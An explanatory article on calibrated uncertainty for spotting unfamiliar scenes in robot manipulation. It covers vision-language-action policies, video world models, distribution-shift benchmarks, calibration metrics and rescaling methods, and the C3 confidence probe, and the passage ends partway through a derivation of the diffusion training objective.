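# Detecting unfamiliar scenes in robot manipulation through calibrated uncertainty

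## Why a robot model needs to notice an unfamiliar scene

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with grasping, moving and using objects. On a factory line, an engineer can program every motion in advance because each part arrives in the same place. This is not possible in a kitchen, where the positions of objects vary, so many laboratories now train neural networks on recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. A policy is a network that turns what the robot senses into motion. A world model is a network that predicts what follows from the robot's actions, and a video model is a world model whose predictions are camera frames.

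Both kinds of model learn from a limited set of recordings. They tend to do well in scenes that resemble those recordings (in-distribution scenes) and often do badly in scenes that differ in ways the recordings did not cover (out-of-distribution, or OOD, scenes). The output has the same form in either case, so it gives an operator no warning. One remedy is to have the model report its confidence, which is its estimated probability of being right, from 0 to 1, and to treat low confidence as a sign that the scene is unfamiliar.

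### One task, two kinds of model

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters. This model could control a WidowX 250, a small and fairly cheap robot arm, that has been instructed to pick up a pot in a children's play kitchen. A camera takes one picture, 224 pixels on a side. Two vision networks convert small patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and a connecting network translates these into the format that a language model takes as input. The language model processes them together with the words of the instruction and outputs seven tokens that represent motion instead of words. Three tokens stand for a movement of the gripper through space, three for a rotation, and one for opening or closing. Each token selects one of 256 equal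 steps across the range of motions in the training data, excluding the most extreme 1% at either end. The arm makes its small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second.

No step of this cycle checks whether the picture resembles the training data. The model outputs seven numbers for any picture and any text. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx", and the simulated arm made nearly the same movements as before.

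An action-conditioned video model starts from the same picture of the pot, but it also takes the arm's motions as input and predicts the video the camera would record if the arm carried them out. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a common design. An encoder compresses the picture into a latent space, the compact internal representation the model works in. A second network starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the motions, until a compressed video remains. A decoder then turns that video into ordinary frames.

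Video world models are attractive largely because engineers can use them without moving a real arm. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers can use them to test a policy, compare plans before trying one, or generate extra training data. The survey also describes errors, called hallucinations, in which objects appear from nowhere, vanish or deform in physically impossible ways. In one of the 2025 examples, the arm reaches for the pot, a green object appears in the generated gripper, and the object then changes shape and colour.

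### Five kinds of change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Researchers often study these shifts by making one kind of change at a time, and each kind is called a shift axis. Mei and colleagues used five axes with a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen.

The background axis adds sports equipment, computer accessories and a skeleton to the scene. A person reaching for the pot knows that these objects are irrelevant and ignores them. A network does not start with that knowledge. Every pixel enters its calculation, and it can learn that the pixels behind the pot do not matter only if the background varies in its training data.

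To vary the lighting, the researchers changed the colour of the lamps. Human vision largely discounts the colour of the light, so a white pot looks white in both daylight and lamplight. But a red lamp changes nearly all of a network's input values. Under extreme lighting, the video model shifted the colours of the generated scene towards those in its training data.

Clutter means extra objects in the workspace. A person looking for a pot ignores them, but an extra object may hide part of the target from a robot's camera, or look so much like the target that the robot reaches for it instead. In one *OpenVLA* test, an arm had to put yellow corn on a pink plate while a green toy dinosaur that was not in the training scenes stood at the back of the sink.

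Changes along the target-object axis replace the object to be grasped or arrange it in a way the model has not seen. Another *OpenVLA* test used a pink cup where the training recordings had a blue one. A person who can lift one cup can lift the other, but a network may have tied the motion to the colour. In this test, none of the policies compared could handle the blue cup reliably, probably because it blended into the colour of the sink, so the unfamiliar pink cup was the better choice.

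The last axis is the appearance of the end-effector, the tool at the end of the arm, which here is a gripper. Mei and colleagues attached a towel or a plush toy to it, light enough to leave the arm's motion largely unchanged. A policy that works from camera images alone can't sense the gripper's position directly, so it has to locate the gripper in the picture. A video model also has to predict how the towel will hang and swing.

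Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, give the general idea. A robot that can turn on a stove should manage it whatever the size of the knob, the backdrop of the kitchen or the hour of the day. In symbols, the distribution of inputs changes,

$$p(x_{\text{test}}) \neq p(x_{\text{train}}),$$

while the right action for a given input does not,

$$p(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}) = p(y_{\text{train}} \mid x_{\text{train}}).$$

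The technical name is covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the rule linking them to the correct action does not. This definition is easy to apply to a new lamp or backdrop, but an unchanged rule helps less when the target object is new. A wider pot needs a wider grip, and a network trained only on narrow pots has seen no examples of how the rule applies to wide ones.

The five axes do not cover everything that can change. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that policies' performance fell most with two changes outside the list: a moved camera and a different starting pose of the arm.

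### The recordings and the test suites

Two collections of real recordings supply most of the training data for the video models. The first Bridge dataset, from *Bridge Data* (2021), used play kitchens because they are cheap, sturdy and small enough for a small arm. *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) enlarged it to 60,096 trajectories in 24 environments, with most of the trajectories coming from seven toy kitchens. "Bridge" below means this larger version. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is more varied, with 76,000 successful demonstrations in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. It used a larger arm (the Franka Panda), a Robotiq gripper and three cameras. It counted a scene as new only if the robot's workspace changed substantially, so changing the tablecloth was not enough.

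The test suites are simulations. LIBERO (2023) has three suites of ten tasks each, which vary spatial relations, objects and goals, and a fourth with 100 mixed tasks. Its standard test is a weak test of how a model handles unfamiliar scenes. Zhou and colleagues point out that it repeats the training tasks with the same instruction, objects and surroundings, and only shifts the starting positions a little. Two extensions add more variation. LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, contains 10,030 tasks that vary the object layout, camera, starting pose, instruction, light, background texture and image noise. LIBERO-PRO, by Zhou and colleagues, changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The Colosseum is a separate suite of 20 tasks with 14 kinds of change. Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of these tasks with 3D-printed objects to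 check the simulation against a real arm.

Policies have become more robust since these suites appeared. Fei and colleagues ran ten existing policies on LIBERO-Plus in 2025, and the best completed 69.6% of the tasks. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) completes 87.8%, compared with 98.2% under the original conditions. It still fails about one task in eight when the scene changes, up from about one in fifty when the scene stays the same.

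### Unusual input, wrong prediction, failed task

During a rollout, which is one attempt at a task from start to end, a monitor for such a robot might check whether the input is unusual compared with the training data, whether the model's prediction differs from what then happens, or whether the task will fail. These problems often occur together, and people in the field frequently treat them as one, but each can occur without the others.

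When Fei and colleagues replaced the textures of the table and the surrounding scene, OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, still completed 92.4% of its tasks, compared with 97.1% with the original textures. An alarm that stopped the robot at every new texture would have correctly detected the change, but more than 90% of those stops would have interrupted a task the robot was going to complete.

The same pattern holds for harsher changes than new textures. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks under the seven LIBERO-Plus kinds of change, with 20 rollouts for each pairing of task and change. The robot succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 rollouts, and each of the 70 pairings included both successes and failures. The kind of change affected the odds of failure but did not determine the outcome of any single attempt.

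A task can also fail in a scene that looks almost exactly like the training data. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the gripper moved to where the bottle usually stood and closed on nothing. Removing one bottle from a table of groceries changes little of the image, so a detector that compares whole images could easily miss it. A video model that showed the gripper closing on nothing would be correctly predicting a failed task.

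The green object in the gripper is a wrong prediction in a familiar kind of scene, taken from the held-out part of the dataset the model was trained on. The error could not affect the result, because the real arm had made its attempt before the model generated any frames. The same error would matter a good deal if an engineer were using the generated video to decide whether a policy was safe to run.

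A video model's prediction can be checked against later camera frames, but there is no equally simple check for a policy's actions. Several different motions can lift the same pot, and a motion unlike the demonstrator's may also be good. This is one reason researchers who study policies tend to focus directly on whether the task will fail.

### What an operator can do with a probability

A model can be unsure for two quite different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If it has never seen a gripper with a towel on it, a few hundred recordings of towelled grippers would remove most of the doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data of the same kind would not remove. The pot may be empty or full of water, and the picture does not show which. On the project page for *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei and colleagues give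 mass and friction as examples of properties the camera cannot observe. A million more films could teach a model how often pots slip from the gripper, but not whether this one will. (The line depends on the sensors. A robot that could weigh the pot would turn part of this randomness into something it could learn about.)

Only epistemic uncertainty marks a scene as unfamiliar, and a single confidence number does not separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. In ordinary Bridge footage of an arm grasping a red spoon, the video model of Mei and colleagues assigned high uncertainty to the areas hidden behind the arm. This was reasonable, since nobody could know exactly what those areas looked like. But an operator who read every low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar scene would mistake this ordinary scene for one.

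The obvious alternative is to measure novelty directly, and Zhu and colleagues include a simple novelty score for comparison. They compare the policy's internal representation of the new image and instruction with those stored from familiar scenes, then subtract the highest similarity from 1. A score of 0.3, for example, is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same network. It also describes only the input, so the operator can't tell from it how likely the robot is to drop the pot.

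A calibrated probability does. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the cases given 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. If $p$ is a calibrated probability that the task will succeed, the operator should step in whenever

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{failure}} > C_{\text{check}},$$

where the two costs are those of a failure and of an interruption. If a spilled pot takes ten minutes to clean up and a check takes one, the robot should call for help whenever $p$ falls below 0.9. A novelty score cannot go into this inequality. Nor can a video model's confidence that some patch of a frame is accurate, however well calibrated, because that is a probability of a different event.

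Calibration alone is also not enough. The robot in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues succeeded in about 54% of its shifted rollouts. A monitor that reported a 54% chance of success for each of them would have been calibrated on that set but would not have helped identify the failures. A harder problem is that engineers establish the agreement between confidence and frequency on data they already have. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their method's theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution, and an unfamiliar scene is by definition outside it.

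## How calibration is measured and why a changed scene can break it

An engineer can check a robot's confidence only against a record of how past cases turned out. Let $C$ be the reported confidence, and let $Y$ equal 1 if the prediction was right or the attempt succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

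*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) applies this definition to robot policies, where $Y$ records whether the robot completed its task. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies it to classifiers, where $Y$ records whether the predicted label was correct. In both cases, the probability on the left is an average over a collection of inputs that the formula does not specify, so a model can satisfy the definition in one kitchen and violate it in another.

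### Building a reliability diagram

Too few cases usually share exactly the same confidence to measure accuracy at each value, so engineers group similar values. They run the model on $n$ cases, record the confidence and outcome of each, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins. For each bin $B_m$, they compute the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, which is the share of cases in the bin that the model got right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar per bin. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every bar ends on the diagonal. A bar that ends below the diagonal shows that the model was overconfident, meaning it was right less often than its confidence implied. A bar that ends above shows that it was underconfident.

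Two numbers condense the diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|, \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_m \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

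Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds. A large gap may come from three unlucky attempts, and the MCE would still count it at full size.

In this invented example, a model makes 1,000 predictions in a familiar scene, 250 at each of four confidence levels. It then makes another 1,000 in a changed scene, where its confidences happen to be the same. The accuracies are rounded to two decimals.

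| Confidence | Accuracy, familiar scene | Gap | Accuracy, changed scene | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each bin holds a quarter of the cases, so the ECE in the familiar scene is $(0.02+0.01+0.03+0.01)/4 = 0.0175$. In the changed scene it is $(0.10+0.15+0.18+0.20)/4 = 0.1575$, and the MCE is 0.20. All four bars now end below the diagonal. At 80% confidence, the model should have been right in 200 of 250 cases, but it was right in only 150.

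### How bins and sample size affect the result

ECE depends on how cases are binned as well as on the model. Equal-width bins divide the confidence range into equal intervals. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of cases, so their edges lie close together where many cases have similar confidences. The two methods can give noticeably different ECEs when most of a model's confidences fall on a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compares them on language models that state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and finds differences in ECE of up to 0.037 on the same answers.

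The number of bins also affects the measured gap. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.65, and 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.75. If one bin holds both groups in equal numbers, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the gap is zero. Narrower bins that separate the groups would show a gap of 0.15 in each.

But narrow bins hold few cases, so chance alone can produce gaps between predicted and observed success rates. In the invented example, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.022, because the success rate over 250 attempts per bin does not match the true probability exactly. The measured 0.0175 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, while 0.1575 is far too large to be due to chance. With only 10 attempts per bin, the perfectly calibrated model's average ECE would rise to about 0.11. This matters in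 robotics, where 40 attempts on a real arm can take a day.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times. With 200 cases and the usual 15 equal-width bins, the measured error was consistently large. They also found that equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates, and that the best number of bins grew with the sample size. The bias can mislead an engineer choosing how to repair a model's confidence. Choosing among three repair methods by the usual ECE led to the best one for only three of ten image classifiers. Choosing by a version with equal-mass bins, which uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, led to the best one for seven.

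The bias also does not cancel out when engineers compare models, because its size can differ from one model to another, according to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019).

More recent work offers rules for choosing the number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that the binned error can be estimated without assumptions about the data only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a rule that ties the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times as much data supports twice as many bins. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) studied a related histogram test for forecasts of continuous quantities. In one worked case, the forecast's errors swung up and down 50 times across the range, and 5,000 samples supported at most 303 bins at the chosen risk of a wrong verdict. The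 swings cancelled out with far fewer bins and were hidden by noise with far more. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the histogram by fitting a classifier that estimates how often the model is right at each confidence level.

### Scores that need no bins

The Brier score and the log loss (also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood) compare each confidence $c_i$ directly with its outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

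Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is lowest when the model reports the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability of success is $r$ and the model reports $c$, the expected penalty is

$$r(1-c)^2 + (1-r)c^2 = (c-r)^2 + r(1-r).$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at $c=r$, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Such scores are therefore useful for training as well as testing, and Mei and colleagues use both scores to train their video model's confidence.

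The two scores differ most in how they treat confident failures, as Zollo and Zemel note. If a robot fails after predicting success with 90% confidence, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log loss is 2.3. At 99.9% confidence, the Brier score is just under its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 6.9 and has no maximum. An engineer who worries more about one confident disaster than about many small errors might prefer the log loss, although a few extreme cases can then dominate the average.

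A Brier score mixes calibration with other things. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the standard decomposition:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty here is the variance of the outcomes, which is greatest when half the attempts succeed. Resolution measures how far the accuracies of the different confidence groups spread around the overall average. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. In the invented example, the Brier score rises only from 0.2035 to 0.2165, although the ECE grows ninefold. Reliability worsens from 0.0004 to 0.026, but the success rate also drops from 51% to 34%. This lowers the uncertainty term from 0.250 to 0.225, because outcomes that are mostly failures are easier to forecast. Brier scores from scenes with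 different success rates are therefore hard to compare.

### Why calibration is not detection

A monitor that always reports the base rate is calibrated but can't pick out the failures, as in the earlier case of the 54% success rate. In the invented example's familiar scene, the base rate is about 51%, and a monitor that always reported this rate would have an ECE of zero.

To measure how well a score separates such cases from the rest, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If the positives are the right predictions,

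$$\text{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}}).$$

For the constant monitor every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the familiar scene | 0.0175 | 0.2035 | 0.595 | 0.74 |
| Model in the changed scene | 0.1575 | 0.2165 | 0.624 | 0.73 |
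| Constant base rate in the familiar scene | 0 | 0.2498 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The constant monitor has the best ECE of the three but is the worst on every other measure in the table. The problem is reversed in the changed scene, where the model's confidence is badly calibrated but still separates right from wrong almost as well as before. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

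An AUROC also means little until the positive cases have been named. The model's confidences pick out wrong predictions fairly well, but using them to tell the changed scene from the familiar one would give an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, because the model reported the same mixture of confidences in both scenes.

Calibration could help detect a changed scene only if it survived the change. If a model's confidence matches its frequency of success at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its overall success rate. A model that stayed calibrated in the changed scene would therefore have had to lower its average confidence from about 0.51 to about 0.34. That drop would reflect its higher failure rate. If a new backdrop left the success rate unchanged, a perfectly calibrated model's average confidence would not change either.

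### Why calibration need not survive the change

Write $r(x)$ for the true probability that the model is right on input $x$, and $c(x)$ for the confidence it reports. Training with the Brier score minimises

$$\int p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\bigl[(c(x)-r(x))^2 + r(x)(1-r(x))\bigr]\,dx.$$

The loss at each $x$ is weighted by the density $p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Where the density is positive, minimizing the loss pulls $c(x)$ towards $r(x)$. Where it is zero, as it may be for pictures of a gripper wrapped in a towel, any value of $c(x)$ gives the same loss, and this is also true of the log loss. The network will still output a number for such a picture, but that number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

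Now suppose that the inputs change from $p_{\text{train}}$ to $p_{\text{test}}$ while $r(x)$ stays the same. The accuracy among cases with confidence $c$ becomes

$$P_{\text{test}}(Y=1 \mid C=c) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\bigl[r(X) \mid c(X)=c\bigr].$$

If a predictor has $c(x)=r(x)$ at every input, old and new, then every $r(X)$ inside the brackets equals $c$, and so does the average. It therefore stays calibrated however the mix of inputs changes.

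Ordinary calibration is a weaker property. It requires only that the average of $r(X)$ be correct within each group of equal confidence, and that average depends on the mixture. Suppose a model reports 0.8 for a pot under white light and also for a pot under red light. It is right 90% of the time in white light and 50% of the time in red. If three quarters of the test pictures have white light, the accuracy is

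$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.8,$$

and the model looks perfectly calibrated. In a room where three quarters of the pictures have red light, the accuracy is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The model has not changed, and neither has its accuracy under either lamp. Red light was not even new to it. The engineer's test had simply averaged over two situations that the model did not distinguish.

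Even a predictor that is right at every $x$ stays right only if $r(x)$ doesn't change. If somebody fills all the pots with water, the pictures look the same but the chance of success is lower, so no function of the picture could give the right probability both before and after.

ECE can also change while the calibration curve stays the same. Roelofs and colleagues point out that the true calibration error depends on both the curve and the distribution of confidences. If a new scene only makes the model output a confidence of 0.8 more often, and the model was already worst calibrated at 0.8, ECE rises.

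### Repairing confidence with Platt and temperature scaling

The easiest way to improve a trained network's calibration is to adjust the confidence it outputs without retraining it. Most methods that do this work on the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. For a single probability $p$, the logit is $z=\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it back into $p$.

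Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on a separate set of cases with known outcomes, and replaces the confidence with

$$c' = \sigma(az+b).$$

The number $a$ stretches or compresses the scores, and $b$ moves all of them up or down. Temperature scaling fits a single number $T$. In a classifier with a list of logits $\mathbf{z}$, one for each class, the new probabilities are

$$\text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T),$$

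where softmax is the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities adding up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even and lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property.

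Engineers usually choose these numbers by minimising the log loss on the calibration set. For temperature scaling, Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the fitted temperature, the model's average log loss on this set equals the average expected if its own probabilities were true. This equality is no longer guaranteed when errors become more common in a new scene, because $T$ is still the value fitted to the old data.

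In the invented example, the confidences in the familiar scene are already nearly correct, so fitting Platt scaling there gives $a$ close to 1 and $b$ close to 0, which changes almost nothing. Using the same values in the changed scene leaves the ECE near 0.16. An engineer who had outcomes from the changed scene could set $b=-0.8$, which would turn the four confidences into roughly 0.10, 0.23, 0.40 and 0.64 and cut the ECE to about 0.02. In the familiar scene, however, the same setting would make the model underconfident, with an ECE of about 0.17.

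Temperature scaling could not make this repair. When a model outputs a single probability, temperature scaling moves either every value towards 0.5 or every value away from it. This repair has to lower 0.8 towards 0.5 and lower 0.2 away from it.

Temperature scaling can also fail when a classifier makes no errors on its calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fitting pushes every confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen by luck when the set is small. Their simplest remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the adjustment can never raise confidence.

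### What image classifiers have shown

Most of the evidence on calibration under shift comes from image classifiers, which researchers can test on tens of thousands of labelled pictures in an afternoon. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the accurate deep networks of the time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a much older and less accurate five-layer network. They attributed this partly to the fact that once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can reduce the log loss further only by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.26%, but Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration and test pictures came from the same distribution.

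Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration without that assumption. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities, and found that accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the median ECE over the distorted sets was 0.102 for an ordinary network and 0.072 after temperature scaling. An ensemble, which averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks, had a median ECE of 0.032. Temperature scaling worsened calibration for a model that predicted clicks on advertisements, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 when the researchers scrambled some of the model's inputs.

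Distortion can improve calibration in some newer networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three older and three newer image networks on 95 distorted versions of ImageNet. The older networks were overconfident, and their calibration worsened with distortion. The newer ones, which were trained on far more images and with stronger safeguards against overfitting, were underconfident on clean images. Distortion reduced their accuracy faster than their confidence, so the two moved closer together and the ECE fell.

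Although the ECE fell, the networks were making more mistakes. Temperature scaling also became harmful. Fitted on clean images, it correctly removed the networks' underconfidence, but that underconfidence had been offsetting the effect of the distortion. For a network called EVA, the ECE was 0.018 higher with scaling than without it at the fourth of five severities, and 0.034 higher at the fifth.

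This pattern did not carry over to a specialised task. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the photographs, calibration error again rose with classification error, even in the newer designs. They attribute the good calibration on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. A laboratory that adapts a general-purpose network to its own arm and kitchen may be closer to the skin-lesion case, but this is a guess by analogy.

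Overconfidence is still a problem. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, measured an ECE of 9.19% for a 50-layer network trained in the standard way on CIFAR-100. In the three models whose training they plotted, one of them a language model, the ECE was lowest early on and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Training longer to gain the last percentage point of accuracy may therefore make calibration worse.

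Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested more natural changes than artificial distortions, such as a different hospital scanner or a different part of the world. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single networks, the most effective fix was to add unrelated pictures (close-ups of textures) to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary pictures. Plain temperature scaling with this addition did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. On several tasks, the addition improved calibration on shifted pictures but worsened it on familiar ones, much as setting $b=-0.8$ does in the invented example.

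The choice of metric can change which method looks better. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) reports that, on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, its method had clearly better accuracy and Brier score than a close competitor but about the same ECE and log loss. Roschewitz and colleagues report both ECE and the Brier score because the Brier score also reflects how often the model is right.

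Their best results overall came from ensembles of three networks, each started from a large pretrained model, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging. Adding the texture pictures, which had helped single networks, often made the ensembles worse. Running three image classifiers side by side takes little compute, but video models often have billions of parameters. Mei and colleagues judged that ensembles of video models would take too much compute, so they trained a single model to report its own confidence.

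## How the C3 video model learns to report its confidence

C3, a method from Mei and colleagues, adds a small network called a probe to a video model that predicts what a robot's camera will see. As the video model generates a clip, the probe estimates how likely each part is to match the real recording.

### From a camera frame to a grid of confidences

In the clip of a WidowX arm reaching for a pot, an encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion compresses the first frame, which is 256 pixels on a side. The standard version of this encoder reduces the frame's 196,608 colour values to a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 4,096 numbers in total. C3 does not compress the video over time, so every frame keeps its own grid.

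A 49-layer diffusion transformer then generates the grids for the future frames by removing noise step by step. (A transformer is the type of network that language models use.) At each step, it takes in the partly cleaned grids and two embeddings, lists of numbers that encode the arm's motions and the current step.

The probe takes its input from the penultimate layer. The features there already combine the scene with the motions, but the last layer has not yet reduced them to a prediction. The probe, a transformer, combines these features with the two embeddings and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for every number in every grid. Mei and colleagues call this subpatch-level confidence, because each grid cell covers a patch of the picture and holds several numbers. Working on the grid avoids the unstable training and heavy computation that they associate with estimating uncertainty pixel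 by pixel.

### What each confidence is a probability of

Let $\hat{x}$ be one number in a generated grid, and let $x^*$ be the number in the same place when the encoder compresses the real video. C3 counts the prediction as right if the two differ by no more than an error threshold $\varepsilon$. The confidence $\hat{q}$ estimates the probability of that event:

$$\hat{q} \approx P\bigl(|\hat{x}-x^*| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; \text{first frame, motions}\bigr).$$

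Each confidence is the probability that one number in a frame is within the threshold. It is not the probability that the whole frame is right, that the scene is familiar, or that the arm will lift the pot. Suppose all 4,096 numbers in a frame have a calibrated confidence of 0.99. The chance that every number is within the threshold would be $0.99^{4096}$, or about $10^{-18}$, if their errors were independent, and 0.99 if the errors always occurred together. Real errors fall between these extremes, since one hallucinated object makes a whole block of numbers wrong at once. The probability for the whole frame therefore depends on how the errors cluster, which the separate confidences don't measure.

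Errors in the grid matter only if they show up in the picture, so Mei and colleagues compared the grid error with three standard measures of picture quality. Its correlation was −0.54 with SSIM, which rises as two pictures become more alike in structure, and 0.73 with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different they look. Their table lists +0.83 for PSNR, a pixel-level measure that also rises as the pictures become more alike. In the text they expect a negative value, so the table is probably missing a minus sign.

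### One threshold or many

The threshold $\varepsilon$ determines what counts as an error. When it is small, even a slight change of colour counts, but when it is large, only gross errors such as a missing pot do. Mei and colleagues built three versions of C3 that handle the threshold differently.

The fixed-scale version uses one threshold, which the engineers choose before training. Its output is easy to interpret, but changing the threshold requires retraining the model.

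The multi-class version divides the possible errors into bins and outputs a probability for each. Adding the probabilities of the bins below a given edge gives the confidence at that threshold.

The continuous-scale version takes the threshold as an extra input. During training, Mei and colleagues drew thresholds at random from 28 values between 0.1 and 1, spaced more closely between 0.1 and 0.3. A user can then supply a threshold and get the matching confidence without retraining the model.

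In this invented example, one number on the gripper has a 50% chance of an error no larger than 0.1, a 70% chance of one no larger than 0.3, and a 95% chance of one no larger than 0.6. A perfect probe of each kind would give these outputs:

| Version | Output |
|---|---|
| Fixed scale, trained at 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Multi-class, with bin edges at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.25, 0.05 |
| Continuous scale, with 0.1 supplied | 0.50 |
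| Continuous scale, with 0.6 supplied | 0.95 |

The multi-class version can never give a lower confidence for a looser threshold, because it only adds probabilities. The continuous version's training loss does not enforce this, so an imperfect probe could give a looser threshold lower confidence than a stricter one.

The continuous version needs the threshold as an input because the threshold keeps changing during training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ConfAL-WM*, attached the same kind of probe to a different video model and worked out what random thresholds would teach a probe without that input. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $h$, and a patch has an error $m$ between them. The best single output is then the share of thresholds larger than the error:

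$$\frac{h-m}{h-l}.$$

During training, the bounds settled near 0.07 and 0.26, so an error of 0.12 would give an output of about 0.74. This score falls steadily as the error grows, but it is not the probability that the error stays within any particular threshold.

### How C3 avoids generating a full video at every training step

To train the probe, engineers have to label each generated number as right or wrong. C3 measures the error in a quantity the video model already predicts, because running every denoising step to produce a finished video for each training update would take a lot of computation.

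During training, the software takes the grid of a real video, $x^*$, and adds random noise $n$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^* + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when the grid is almost clean and close to 0 when it is almost all noise. The network's task is to predict a particular mixture of the noise and the video, called the velocity:

$$v^* = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;n - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;x^*.$$

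Combining the two equations cancels the noise and recovers the clean video:

$$x^* = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;v^*.$$

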